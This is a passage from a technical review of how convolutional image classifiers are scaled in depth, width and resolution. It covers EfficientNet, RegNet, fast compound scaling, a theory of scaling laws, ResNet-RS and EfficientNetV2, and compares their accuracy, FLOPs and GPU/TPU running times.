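| B3 | 12 million | 18.41% | 19.25% | 18.58% |
| B4 | 19 million | 17.11% | 17.98% | 17.26% |
| B5 | 30 million | 16.40% | 16.80% | 16.43% |
| B6 | 43 million | 16.05% | 15.93% | 16.00% |
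| B7 | 66 million | 15.74% | 14.95% | 15.65% |

The power law misses by as much as 1.2 percentage points and the saturating curve by at most 0.4. The power law is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve. "Approximate power law" is a fair description of B0 to B4, but not of the whole family.

The plateau of 15% is much less certain than the bend. The saturating curve has three adjustable constants (the plateau, the multiplier and an exponent, here 1) and there are only eight data points, so it was bound to fit better than a curve with two constants. Other exponents fit nearly as well. With 0.61, the value that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for ResNet-50, the best-fitting plateau drops to 13.3%, and the curve still comes within about half a percentage point of every data point.

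Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size here, because image size and dropout rate rise with it along the series. The curve therefore describes Tan and Le's particular way of enlarging their networks. A different recipe would shift it, as RandAugment did for B5 and B7.

The EfficientNets grew in depth, width and resolution together and their gains still levelled off, so single-dimension scaling can't be the whole explanation. Proportions that suit B0 might suit B7 less well, though. The fixed training set is an obvious candidate for the rest. But all eight models were trained on the same amount of data, so a curve fitted to their errors can't show how much of the 15% depends on dataset size and how much is constant.

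### Why error stops falling when the other quantity is the bottleneck

The formulas so far describe measurements without explaining them. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) offered a theory of why error approaches a limit and what sets that limit.

Suppose the training set is fixed and the network gets wider. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the predictions of very wide networks approach those of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data. At a finite width w, the predictions scatter around this limit because training starts from random parameters, and the variance of the scatter shrinks as 1/w. If the loss changes smoothly with the predictions, then

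L(w) ≈ L_∞ + k/w

where k is a constant and L_∞ is the loss of the infinitely wide network. L_∞ depends on the training data, so extra width can't reduce it. Once a network is wide enough, it already does almost what an infinitely wide one would do, and widening it further only removes the remaining scatter.

The same reasoning applies when the network is fixed and the dataset grows. Averages over a random sample of D training examples have a variance proportional to 1/D. As D grows, the trained parameters approach those that unlimited data would give, and the loss approaches a limit set by the size of the network. The gap between the loss and this limit is proportional to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call both cases variance-limited.

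To explain how quickly the limit itself falls, Bahri and colleagues treat the data as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions. They take d to be much smaller than the number of pixels because photographs of objects have millions of pixel values but vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and shape. With D training examples spread over this surface, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples.

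If the network fits every training example exactly, and both its output and the correct answer change smoothly, the two stay close near those examples. The loss is therefore at most a constant times D^(−1/d), and it usually falls faster. A network that approximates the true function with short straight pieces makes errors proportional to the square of the distance to the nearest training example, and a squared-error loss squares them again, which gives D^(−4/d). With d = 20, for example, the loss would fall as D^(−0.2), so doubling the data would reduce it by 13%.

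A similar argument applies to parameters when data are unlimited, because added parameters let the network divide the surface into smaller regions. Bahri and colleagues call these cases resolution-limited and use them to explain why exponents differ between datasets, whereas the approach to a plateau should look the same everywhere.

Controlled experiments supported the predictions. To test how error approaches a plateau, Bahri and colleagues trained networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several architectures and datasets. On artificial data whose dimension d they could choose, the other exponents matched 4/d. On standard image datasets, the link to dimension was less clear.

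When only the width grows, the number of parameters is proportional to w², so a remainder of k/w corresponds to m^(−0.5). Rosenfeld and colleagues' earlier fits gave values of β close to this, between 0.51 and 0.54, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the action images. The match may be a coincidence, because they measured top-1 error, which is not a smooth loss, and most of their networks were much narrower than the theory assumes. The steeper 43/m for the EfficientNets isn't comparable, because depth and resolution grew as well.

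The theory helps explain the plateau on ImageNet but can't predict where it lies. Even B7 has layers of only a few thousand channels for more than a million images, while the experiments on wide networks used many more channels than images. *Understanding the Performance of Deep Computer Vision Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about networks for small devices, because scaling laws mostly describe very large scales. It adds that these laws come mainly from language models. That is true of the work by Kaplan and colleagues, but many of the experiments by Bahri and colleagues used images.

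Rosenfeld points to another gap in the theory, which assumes that networks fit their training data perfectly. It therefore probably does not cover the plateau in the teacher and student experiment, where the error stopped falling even though both the network and the dataset grew.

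## 2020 to 2021: other ratios, and running time instead of operation counts

Tan and Le found their factors of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 through a search on one small image classifier, and they measured computation in FLOPs. Researchers who worked on other tasks, on smaller networks or with graphics processors (GPUs) soon tried other proportions, many of which worked as well or better.

### Detection, video and very small networks

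An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Tan, Pang and Le (2019), in *EfficientDet*, built theirs from an EfficientNet, a second network that merges its feature maps, and small networks that predict the boxes and names. A grid search over so many depths and widths would have cost too much, so they set most of the scaling rule by hand. For a compound coefficient φ, the merging network and the image grow as

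channels = 64 · 1.35^φ, layers = 3 + φ, image side = 512 + 128·φ

The factor 1.35 was the best of six values tried for EfficientDet. The paper calls its scaling rule heuristic and says it might not be optimal, but the rule worked better than enlarging the same detector along only one dimension.

They also tried keeping the image at 640 pixels while the rest of the detector grew, and were surprised that the trade-off between accuracy and latency hardly changed. At similar accuracy, the detectors with fixed image size needed many more parameters but had fewer activations and used less memory. A scaling rule for detectors could therefore leave out resolution with little effect on the trade-off between accuracy and latency.

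A designer can enlarge a video network along more dimensions than an image network, because a clip can also be longer or have more frames per second. In *X3D*, Feichtenhofer (2020) started from a tiny network that took a single frame as input and used 20.7 million FLOPs. It classified 47.75% of clips correctly on Kinetics-400, a dataset with about 240,000 training videos of 400 human actions. At each step, Feichtenhofer trained six candidates, each enlarged along one dimension so that its FLOPs roughly doubled, and kept the best.

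The first step widened only the inner layers of each block, which raised accuracy to 55.0%. Adding depth instead would have given 51.3%. The next steps added a second frame, larger images, more layers and longer clips. None of the first ten steps widened the whole network, although it started with very few channels. Unlike Tan and Le's rule, the procedure had no fixed ratio between the dimensions, since each step could expand a different one.

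The resulting networks beat video versions of EfficientNet-B0, B3 and B4 by 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3 percentage points on the validation set, with 19 to 32% fewer FLOPs. Most of that lead can't come from better proportions, because the gap was already 1.9 points at B0, before Tan and Le's scaling rule was applied. From B0 to B4, the gap grew by 0.4 points on the validation set and by 1.0 on the test set (from 1.8 to 2.8), so proportions might account for 0.4 to 1.0 points.

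Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Rubik's Cube*, shrank B0 instead of enlarging it. Setting φ to −1 in Tan and Le's rule should give a good network with half of B0's FLOPs. They compared it with other ways of getting down to about 200 million FLOPs, using 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each:

| Method of shrinking B0 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Resolution × 0.70 | 74.9% |
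| Tan and Le's rule in reverse (depth × 0.80, width × 0.89, resolution × 0.86) | 75.8% |
| Depth × 0.45 | 76.5% |
| Width × 0.65 | 77.2% |
| Han and colleagues' formula | 77.6% |

Here the compound rule lost to two of the three single-dimension methods, whereas it had won every comparison when Tan and Le enlarged networks.

To get their formula, Han and colleagues trained 100 random variants of B0 with depth, width and resolution factors between 0.35 and 2.8. They selected the 20% with the best combinations of accuracy and FLOPs and fitted smooth curves for how resolution and depth should change with the budget. If c is the share of B0's FLOPs that a designer can spend, the width takes whatever is left:

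w = √(c / (d·r²))

The good networks at half of B0's FLOPs mostly had resolution factors between 0.8 and 1.4 and width factors below 1. Their depth factors varied fourfold, from 0.5 to 2.

On the full ImageNet dataset, this formula's accuracy advantage over the reversed rule grew as the network shrank, from 0.3 points at 200 million FLOPs to 0.7 at 100 million, 2.0 at 50 million and 3.2 at 24 million (59.9% against 56.7%). The formula's smallest network also had more parameters (2.0 million against 1.3 million), which may explain part of its lead. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to the reversed rule cutting resolution too much. Four steps down from B0, the input image is only about 128 pixels wide, so the last stage works on a 4×4 map.

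So near B0 the exact proportions hardly matter, but the scaling rule works less well the further a designer shrinks the network. It could also get worse as the network grows, although a large network wouldn't be short of input pixels.

### RegNet: the best depth stays the same

All these networks are larger or smaller versions of a single starting network. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) instead looked for the best networks at each level of computation, without requiring the large ones to be enlarged copies of the small ones.

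They began with about 10¹⁸ possible networks of four stages, in which every stage had its own depth, width and block settings. They trained random samples of 500 networks with about 400 million FLOPs each, for only ten epochs, and studied what the good ones had in common. In the good networks, width rose roughly in a straight line from one block to the next:

width of block j ≈ w₀ + w_a · j

where w₀ is the starting width and w_a the increase per block. The widths are then rounded so that all the blocks in a stage match. Radosavovic and colleagues named the networks that follow this pattern RegNets. Six numbers specify one, compared with 16 for a network in the original collection.

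They then sampled 100 RegNets at each of several levels of computation and trained each for 25 epochs. The best depth was about 20 blocks, or 60 layers, at every level, although they had sampled networks with up to 63 blocks. When they fixed the depth at 20 blocks and trained for 100 epochs, the networks did as well as networks whose depth could vary. The best image size also stayed at 224 pixels, even for networks with more FLOPs.

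If depth and resolution both stay constant, all the extra computation goes into width. This is single-dimension scaling, which had done clearly worse than compound scaling in Tan and Le's experiments. Differences in training may partly explain the discrepancy. Radosavovic and colleagues trained briefly, with weight decay as the only regularisation, and larger images or more layers might improve accuracy only with longer or better-regularised training.

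They used the same basic recipe, with 100 epochs, to compare RegNets with EfficientNets. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each family. The times are for classifying 64 images on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, and RegNetY is a RegNet with squeeze-and-excitation:

| EfficientNet | FLOPs | Error | Time | RegNetY | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 billion | 24.9% | 34 ms | 0.4 billion FLOPs | 25.9% | 19 ms |
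| B1 | 0.7 billion | 24.1% | 52 ms | 0.6 billion FLOPs | 24.5% | 19 ms |
| B2 | 1.0 billion | 23.4% | 68 ms | 0.8 billion FLOPs | 23.7% | 22 ms |
| B3 | 1.8 billion | 22.5% | 114 ms | 1.6 billion FLOPs | 22.0% | 39 ms |
| B4 | 4.2 billion | 21.2% | 240 ms | 4.0 billion FLOPs | 20.6% | 68 ms |
| B5 | 9.9 billion | 21.5% | 504 ms | 8.0 billion FLOPs | 20.1% | 113 ms |

The small EfficientNets are more accurate than the RegNets they are compared with, and the large ones are less accurate. But B5 does worse than B4 here, so there is a problem with how the large EfficientNets were trained. B0's error is 1.2 points higher than in Tan and Le's conference paper and B5's is 4.8 points higher, so the basic training recipe evidently hurts large EfficientNets far more than small ones. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the same procedure as ImageNet, B5 trails the comparable RegNetY by only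 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 on ImageNet.

With a better training recipe, B4 beats RegNetY at 4 billion FLOPs. Dollár and colleagues used augmentation and 200 epochs to train B4 and a RegNetY with the same parameter and activation counts as the one in the table. B4's error fell to 17.4% and the RegNetY's to 18.4%, so B4 went from 0.6 points behind to 1.0 point ahead. They also searched for a RegNetY at 4 billion FLOPs while letting the image size vary, and the one they found had an error of 18.0%. The advantage of 224-pixel images may therefore also be a result of the basic recipe.

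The difference in speed remained. In Dollár and colleagues' timings, one training epoch took 19.2 minutes for B4 and 6.4 minutes for the 224-pixel RegNetY.

### Why FLOPs predict running time badly

In the table above, B5 needs about a quarter more FLOPs than the RegNetY beside it but takes 4.5 times as long. In 2021 Li, Tan and colleagues explained such mismatches with a simple hardware model in *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*. A chip has to do arithmetic and move numbers to and from memory. Let W be the network's FLOPs, Q the number of bytes moved, b the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and C the chip's peak rate of arithmetic. The ratio I = W/Q is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves.

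If I is below C/b, data arrive too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. The chip then computes at a rate of only I·b, so the running time is

W / (I·b) = Q / b

and the FLOPs have cancelled out. Memory traffic alone sets the time. If I is above C/b, the time is W/C, and FLOPs are the right measure. (Li and colleagues also divide by an efficiency factor, since no chip reaches these ideal rates.)

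GPUs and Google's TPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, which give them about 35 times the peak arithmetic rate of a typical CPU. Memory bandwidth has grown much less, so a network needs a high ratio I to keep these chips busy. Li and colleagues found that EfficientNets reach only about a tenth of the required ratio. Depthwise convolutions cause much of this shortfall, because they do little arithmetic on each value the chip fetches and stores. Tan and Le had timed their networks on a single CPU core, where the shortfall matters less.

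Memory traffic is hard to read off a network's design, so Dollár and colleagues used activations as a stand-in. To test it, they enlarged B0 by four different rules, up to almost 100 times its FLOPs. They timed one epoch of ImageNet training in PyTorch on eight Volta GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, using the largest batch that fitted. These are the correlations with running time:

| Measure | Correlation with running time |
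|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.56 |
| FLOPs | 0.81 |
| Activations | 0.99 |

FLOPs predict running time well as long as the designer sticks to one scaling rule. For width alone, the correlation was also 0.99. But FLOPs don't predict running time well when the designer is choosing between rules.

Activations are also an imperfect predictor of running time. Across three base networks the correlation fell to 0.95, because some operations are slower than others. Some of the biggest networks took longer than predicted from their activations, as expected from Li and colleagues' model once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The result is for GPUs, not phones or CPUs.

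### How activations grow under each rule

Splitting the extra computation equally would multiply depth by 1.26, width by 1.12 and resolution by 1.12 for each doubling of FLOPs. Tan and Le's constants are close to this split but favour resolution, which accounts for 43% of the growth in FLOPs on a logarithmic scale. When Dollár and colleagues scaled B0 by the equal split, the resulting networks closely matched the original EfficientNets in accuracy and running time.

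They then varied the split. Suppose a rule multiplies FLOPs by s, and let α (a different quantity from Tan and Le's α) be the share of the growth that goes to width. Depth and resolution divide the rest equally. Since FLOPs are proportional to d·w²·r², the factors are

d = s^((1−α)/2), w = s^(α/2), r = s^((1−α)/4)

Activations are proportional to d·w·r², so they grow by

s^((1−α)/2) · s^(α/2) · s^((1−α)/2) = s^(1−α/2)

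With all the growth in width (α = 1), activations grow as s^0.5. The equal split (α = 1/3) gives s^0.83, which is nearly as fast as FLOPs. Dollár and colleagues recommend α = 0.8, which puts most of the growth into width but still adds some depth and resolution, and gives s^0.6. They call it fast compound scaling. For s = 16, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Depth | Width | Resolution | Parameters | Activations |
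|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | × 16 | × 1 | × 1 | × 16 | × 16 |
| Resolution alone | × 1 | × 1 | × 4 | × 1 | × 16 |
| Tan and Le's constants | × 2.2 | × 1.5 | × 1.8 | × 4.9 | × 10.7 |
| Equal split | × 2.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | × 6.3 | × 10.1 |
| Width-heavy, α = 0.8 | × 1.3 | × 3.0 | × 1.15 | × 12.1 | × 5.3 |
| Width alone | × 1 | × 4 | × 1 | × 16 | × 4 |

All six networks would need the same number of FLOPs. If activations determine the running time, the width-heavy network should take about half as long as one scaled by Tan and Le's constants. The saving grows with size because the exponents differ.

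The formula ignores depthwise convolutions and rounding, but it predicts activation growth in the real networks fairly well. From B0 to B5, FLOPs grow about 26-fold and activations 15-fold, while the formula with Tan and Le's constants predicts 16-fold growth in activations. When Dollár and colleagues used the width-heavy rule to enlarge B0 to 16 billion FLOPs, activations grew 9.2-fold, compared with a predicted 9.4-fold.

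### Similar accuracy, different speed

Dollár and colleagues trained B0 and two RegNets at several values of α, up to 4 billion FLOPs. Every value below 1 gave similar accuracy. On B0, all of these values gave clearly higher accuracy than scaling width alone, and the gap widened as the networks grew. Running times differed a lot, and at α = 0.8 the networks were almost as fast as those scaled in width alone.

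Scaling width alone worked better on RegNets than on B0, probably because of the type of convolution. RegNets use group convolutions, which divide the channels into groups and let each filter read all the channels in its group. Dollár and colleagues widened the groups along with the network, so each filter read more channels. In B0's depthwise convolutions, each filter reads only one channel, however wide the layer is. Scaling width alone worked less well on RegNets that used depthwise convolutions. This helps to reconcile the 2020 RegNet result, in which only width grew, with Tan and Le's poor results for width.

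Here are B4 and B5 beside networks that Dollár and colleagues enlarged by the width-heavy rule. The errors are after 200 epochs with the same recipe:

| Network | FLOPs | Parameters | Activations | Minutes per epoch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.4 billion | 19.3 million | 49.5 million | 19.2 | 17.4% |
| B0 enlarged by the width-heavy rule | 4.1 billion | 36.1 million | 29.2 million | 11.1 | 17.7% |
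| EfficientNet-B5 | 10.3 billion | 30.4 million | 98.9 million | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| B0 enlarged by the width-heavy rule | 16.2 billion | 122.8 million | 61.8 million | 25.8 | 16.8% |
| RegNetY enlarged by the width-heavy rule | 15.5 billion | 72.3 million | 30.7 million | 16.4 | 16.8% |

At about 4 billion FLOPs, the width-heavy version of B0 trains in 42% less time than B4, but its error is 0.3 points higher. After 400 epochs, the difference is only 0.1 points. The RegNetY in the last row is faster and more accurate than B4 despite having 3.5 times as many FLOPs.

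The width-heavy rule produces many more parameters, about four times as many in the 16-billion-FLOP version of B0 as in B5. This matters for a phone app that users have to download, but less in a data centre. The rule also seems to use FLOPs a little less well at the larger size, since that network takes 57% more FLOPs than B5 to reach about the same error. This is weak evidence, because both networks are near the flat end of the curve, where a large change in FLOPs barely changes the error.

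Scaling the dimensions together therefore helps, as Tan and Le found, but other proportions can give nearly the same accuracy as theirs. From B0 up to a few billion FLOPs, a designer can shift most of the growth from depth and resolution to width, which lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most and cuts running time on a GPU by almost half. The experiments stop at 16 billion FLOPs, less than half of B7's 37 billion, so the proportions could still matter more for accuracy in the largest models.

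### Other fast proportions

Dollár and colleagues saved time by favouring width, but others who optimised for speed chose different ratios. *Towards Latency-aware DNN Optimization with GPU Runtime Analysis and Tail Effect Elimination* (2020) proposes leaving depth unchanged and increasing width and resolution. An extra layer always adds time on a GPU, whereas a small layer leaves part of the chip idle and can be enlarged without adding time. EfficientNets modified this way gained 2.1 to 4.0 points of accuracy at similar latency.

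Li and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They kept the form of Tan and Le's rule but let φ stand for a latency budget instead of a FLOPs budget, and scored each combination of factors on both accuracy and latency. On GPUs and TPUs, the best combinations increased depth much faster than width or resolution. Their largest GPU network had 79 layers and took 368-pixel images. When they scored the same base network on accuracy alone, they arrived at Tan and Le's original factors, which gave 49 layers and 600-pixel images.

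The activation formula partly explains this apparent contradiction of the width-heavy rule. Activations grow in proportion to depth and to the square of resolution. Starting from 16 layers and 224 pixels, the deeper network multiplies activations by 4.9 × 2.7 ≈ 13 before any change in width, and the one with larger images by 3.1 × 7.2 ≈ 22. Li and colleagues thus saved memory traffic mainly by keeping the images small, and used some of the saving to add layers. Dollár and colleagues also slowed the growth in image size, but used the saving to widen the network.

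The two groups also started from different networks. Li and colleagues used a new base network, found by search, that replaces some depthwise convolutions with ordinary ones. The resulting family, EfficientNet-X, is up to twice as fast as EfficientNet at comparable accuracy, but much of that gain comes from the new layers rather than the new proportions.

Which scaling rule works better also depends on the hardware. On a server CPU with its vector instructions switched off, running time followed FLOPs closely, and Tan and Le's original rule worked slightly better than the latency-based one. With them switched on, the latency-based rule was slightly better. No single set of proportions is fastest on every machine, so a designer who wants speed should measure it on the one that will run the network.

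### Enlarging a small network or searching for a large one

Ideally, a designer would search for the best network directly at the target size. An EfficientNet has around 30 adjustable settings, so for large networks this search takes too much computation, and designers use a scaling rule instead. RegNets have only six settings, counting image size, so Dollár and colleagues could search for large networks directly and compare them with scaled-up ones.

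For each search, they drew 32 random RegNets of the target size, trained them for 100 epochs and kept the best. At 4 billion FLOPs, that comes to roughly 17 days on eight GPUs for RegNetY. They set these networks against ones enlarged by the width-heavy rule from a base of 0.5 billion FLOPs. RegNetZ is a variant with inverted bottlenecks, the kind of block that EfficientNet uses:

| Network | Origin | FLOPs | Parameters | Error after 400 epochs |
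|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY | Enlarged from 0.5 billion | 4.1 billion | 36.2 million | 18.3% |
| RegNetY | Searched at 4 billion | 4.1 billion | 22.4 million | 17.7% |
| RegNetZ | Enlarged from 0.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 41.1 million | 17.0% |
| RegNetZ | Searched at 4 billion | 4.0 billion | 28.1 million | 16.9% |
| RegNetY | Enlarged from 0.5 billion | 16.2 billion | 112.7 million | 16.9% |
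| RegNetY | Searched at 4 billion, then enlarged | 15.5 billion | 72.3 million | 16.6% |

Searching directly lowered the error by 0.6 points for RegNetY but by only 0.1 points for RegNetZ, which is within the variation between runs. At 16 billion FLOPs, where a full search would have taken several weeks, searching at an intermediate size and enlarging the best network gave an error 0.3 points lower than enlarging the smallest network 32-fold.

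The networks found by search also had about a third fewer parameters, because they had fewer blocks in the last stage, where the layers are widest. Radosavovic and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their large RegNets, which had most of their blocks in the third stage and very few in the fourth. No choice of d, w and r can produce this pattern, because every stage grows by the same factors. Some of the accuracy that scaling fails to gain may be due to this restriction rather than to the split between depth, width and resolution.

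Differences between designs shrank as the networks grew. RegNetY's error was 2.2 points higher than RegNetZ's at 0.5 billion FLOPs and 0.8 points higher at 16 billion. The relative difference also fell, from about 10% to 5%. Dollár and colleagues suggest that optimising the design may matter less for large networks on ImageNet. The differences would also shrink if the training images limited accuracy, because every design would then level off at about the same error.

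## 2021: training length, image size and the revised EfficientNet

The earlier scaling rules came from short training runs or small networks. Radosavovic and colleagues found RegNet's proportions in runs of 10 to 25 epochs, and Tan and Le searched for theirs using networks with about twice B0's FLOPs. In 2021 Bello and colleagues, also at Google, trained ResNets of many sizes in full-length runs. They found that the best way to enlarge a network depends on how long it trains.

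"Revisiting ResNets" tested networks at widths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the standard, depths of 26, 50, 101, 200, 300, 350 and 400 layers, and resolutions of 128, 160, 224, 320 and 448 pixels. Each network trained for 350 epochs, as the EfficientNets had. Larger networks got more regularisation, with dropout rates of up to 0.75.

In the sweep, Bello and colleagues measured accuracy on about 25,000 images held back from the training set. These seem easier than the official validation images, since ResNet-200 scores 85.5% on them and 82.2% on the validation set with nearly the same recipe. The sweep's accuracies are therefore not comparable with those in the EfficientNet tables.

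### Where the power law breaks

In this sweep, error followed a power law in FLOPs for the smaller networks but not for the larger ones. Among the smaller networks, it hardly mattered whether the FLOPs went into depth, width or resolution. Gains from larger images shrank beyond 320 pixels, although going from 320 to 448 pixels nearly doubles the computation.

Bello and colleagues attribute the break to the fixed dataset, noting that clean power laws, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues, came from experiments with practically unlimited data. Their explanation is plausible, but the sweep did not vary the number of images, and they did not fit a curve that would give a plateau. Their comparison of training lengths is better evidence that overfitting plays a part.

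### Width for short training, depth for long training

For this comparison they started from a 101-layer ResNet. They either deepened it to 200, 300 and 400 layers or widened it by factors of 1.5 and 2, at four image sizes from 128 to 320 pixels. They then compared accuracy at equal time per training step on TPUs:

| Epochs | Regularisation | More accurate for the same step time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Flips, crops and weight decay | Width |
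| 100 | Flips, crops and weight decay | Depends on image size |
| 350 | RandAugment, label smoothing, dropout and, from 224 pixels, stochastic depth | Depth, by a large margin at every image size |

In the 350-epoch runs, widening a network sometimes lowered its accuracy despite the stronger regularisation. Bello and colleagues suspect overfitting, because widening adds more parameters than deepening does.

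If every stage of a network grows by the same factor, doubling the FLOPs doubles the parameters, whether the growth is in depth or in width. But ResNets are usually deepened by adding more blocks to some stages than to others. Each stage has twice as many channels (w) as the one before and a feature map half as wide (r). A block's FLOPs depend on w²r², so they are the same in every stage, but its parameters depend only on w², so they quadruple from one stage to the next. Adding blocks to the earlier stages therefore increases computation while adding relatively few parameters.

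ResNet-200 has 66 blocks, twice as many as ResNet-101, and all the extra blocks are in the second and third of the four stages. With the small architectural changes that Bello and colleagues made, ResNet-101 has 64 million parameters and ResNet-200 has 93 million, only 1.45 times as many. The 400-layer network has four times as many blocks as ResNet-101 but only about three times as many block parameters, whereas doubling the width quadruples the block parameters. Wide networks also have fewer activations for the same FLOPs, so at equal step time they can be even larger.

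Longer training seems to favour depth by itself, though some of the effect at 350 epochs could come from the different regularisation used in those runs. They included stochastic depth, which had helped very deep networks on CIFAR and might have favoured depth here too. But scaling depth also worked better at 128 and 160 pixels, where Bello and colleagues did not use stochastic depth. Width had also lost its consistent advantage by 100 epochs, although the regularisation was the same as at 10.

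Overfitting may not be the only reason. Ten epochs could be too few for a very deep network to catch up, even if neither network overfits.

This result helps to explain why RegNet's designers preferred to leave depth fixed and add width. In the conference version of their paper, Bello and colleagues say that this strategy works well only when overfitting does not occur. The result is harder to reconcile with the width-heavy rule of Dollár and colleagues, which did well after 200 and 400 epochs. Size may account for the difference, since the largest network they scaled from B0 with that rule had 123 million parameters, while a 101-layer ResNet at double width has well over 150 million. Their rule is also less extreme than the widening in this comparison because it still adds some depth and resolution.

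### What the recipe contributed

Bello and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a ResNet could gain without growing at all. They took ResNet-200 with 256-pixel images and changed its training one step at a time, then made two small changes to the architecture:

| Change, added to those above it | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recipe, 90 epochs | 79.0% |
| Learning rate falls along a cosine curve | 79.3% |
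| 350 epochs | 78.8% |
| Moving average of the parameters | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% |
| Stochastic depth | 80.6% |
| RandAugment | 81.0% |
| Dropout | 80.7% |
| Smaller weight decay | 82.2% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 82.9% |
| Changes to the first layers and to downsampling | 83.4% |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class. The training recipe accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained. That is more than the 2.7 points between EfficientNet-B3 and B7, even though B7 uses about twenty times as many FLOPs.

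The total is more informative than the individual steps because each step's effect depends on the steps before it. Reducing the weight decay lowered ResNet-200's accuracy on the held-back images by 0.8 points without the other regularisation, but raised it by 0.2 points with label smoothing, RandAugment, stochastic depth and dropout in place. Weight decay is also a form of regularisation, and too much regularisation can hurt a network's accuracy. It isn't clear why the same change raised accuracy by 1.5 points on the validation set.

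Similar changes to the training recipe also raised the accuracy of a video version of ResNet-50 on Kinetics-400 from 73.4% to 77.4%, with no change of architecture.

### ResNet-RS against B6 and B7

With the new recipe, Bello and colleagues built a family of networks called ResNet-RS, which have from 50 to 420 layers, standard width and images of 160 to 320 pixels. The next table compares two of them with the largest EfficientNets, with the FLOPs converted to multiply-adds. Step times are for training on 1,024 images with eight TPU cores, and memory is for 32 images per core:

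| Network | Image side | Accuracy | Parameters | FLOPs | Step time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 528 | 84.0% | 43 million | 19 billion | 3.0 s | 16.6 GB |
| ResNet-RS-350 | 256 | 84.0% | 164 million | 35 billion | 1.1 s | 7.3 GB |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 84.7% | 66 million | 37 billion | 6.0 s | 28.3 GB |
| ResNet-RS-420 | 320 | 84.4% | 192 million | 64 billion | 2.1 s | 15.5 GB |

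ResNet-RS-350 has 3.8 times as many parameters as B6 and needs 1.8 times as many FLOPs, but it trains 2.7 times faster and uses less than half the memory. On a V100 GPU, it is 3.3 times faster. This is mostly because EfficientNets produce many activations and do little arithmetic on each, as Dollár and colleagues and Li and colleagues had pointed out.

The largest models are less evenly matched. ResNet-RS-420 trains 2.9 times faster than B7 but is 0.3 points less accurate, and no ResNet-RS matched B7's accuracy. B6's accuracy also comes from the older AutoAugment recipe. Bello and colleagues estimate that RandAugment would add 0.1 to 0.3 points, which would put B6 slightly ahead of ResNet-RS-350.

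The gains still shrank as FLOPs increased, despite the new recipe and different proportions. Each doubling of FLOPs multiplies the error by about 0.92 from ResNet-RS-50 with 160-pixel images to ResNet-RS-152 with 192-pixel images, but by about 0.96 from ResNet-RS-152 with 256-pixel images to ResNet-RS-420.

### Two objections to the compound rule

Bello and colleagues object that a rule found on small networks, or in short training runs, may not hold for large networks trained for longer. Tan and Le ran their grid search near B0, where overfitting is a minor problem. B7 has more than twelve times as many parameters but the same training images, so the best split could easily be different there. The comparison of depth and width shows that the better choice can reverse between short and long training, but it doesn't show at what size the EfficientNet proportions stop working. Dollár and colleagues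 found that several different splits gave similar accuracy up to 4 billion FLOPs.

They also object that B0 may be a poor starting point. The architecture search that produced it used a fixed FLOPs target and a fixed image size of 224 pixels. If 224 pixels was too small for a network with B0's budget, a grid search for the best way to double the FLOPs would favour resolution, because larger images would correct the imbalance. The compound rule would then repeat that correction at every later step, when it was no longer needed. A small error in the constant would grow quickly. After seven steps, γ = 1.15 gives images of 596 pixels, while γ = 1.12 would give 495.

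This is a good argument about method, but the evidence that 224 pixels was the wrong resolution for B0 is weak. When Han and colleagues trained random variants of B0, the good ones at half its FLOPs included resolution factors both above and below 1.

Bello and colleagues tested the rule more directly by training several EfficientNets on smaller images without changing depth or width. These networks had a markedly better trade-off between accuracy and training time, though ResNet-RS was still ahead. So the original images were too large for anyone who cares about speed on a TPU. The test doesn't show whether they were too large for Tan and Le's aim, the best accuracy at a given number of FLOPs.

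"Revisiting ResNets" recommends adding depth where overfitting can occur, adding width otherwise, and increasing image size slowly. Across the whole ResNet-RS family, however, image size grows about as fast relative to FLOPs as it does under Tan and Le's rule. From the smallest model to the largest, FLOPs grow 28-fold and the image side doubles, so resolution accounts for 42% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with 43% under the rule. The main difference is that ResNet-RS starts with smaller images. Its image size does grow more slowly in the upper part of the family, where it stays at 256 pixels from 152 layers to 350.

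For a new task, Bello and colleagues recommend training a few networks of different shapes and sizes for the full number of epochs, rather than replacing the compound rule with another formula. They argue that skipping the architecture search saves enough compute to make up for these training runs. They say they are unsure whether their advice carries over to detection and segmentation, which need larger images.

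### EfficientNetV2

In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) accepted several of these criticisms. They attributed the original family's slow training to very large images, depthwise convolutions in the early layers, and scaling up every stage by the same factor.

Training B6 on 380-pixel images instead of 512-pixel ones raised its accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6% and made training up to 2.2 times faster. With the same batch size, a TPU core processed 76 images per second instead of 42. The smaller images also left room in memory for a larger batch, which raised the rate to 93.

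Training on smaller images helps in this method, which still uses larger images at test time. The benefit is probably the one that Kaiming He and colleagues had found with ResNet-152, where larger test images corrected a mismatch in object size. The result is therefore an argument against training on very large images, but not against testing on them.

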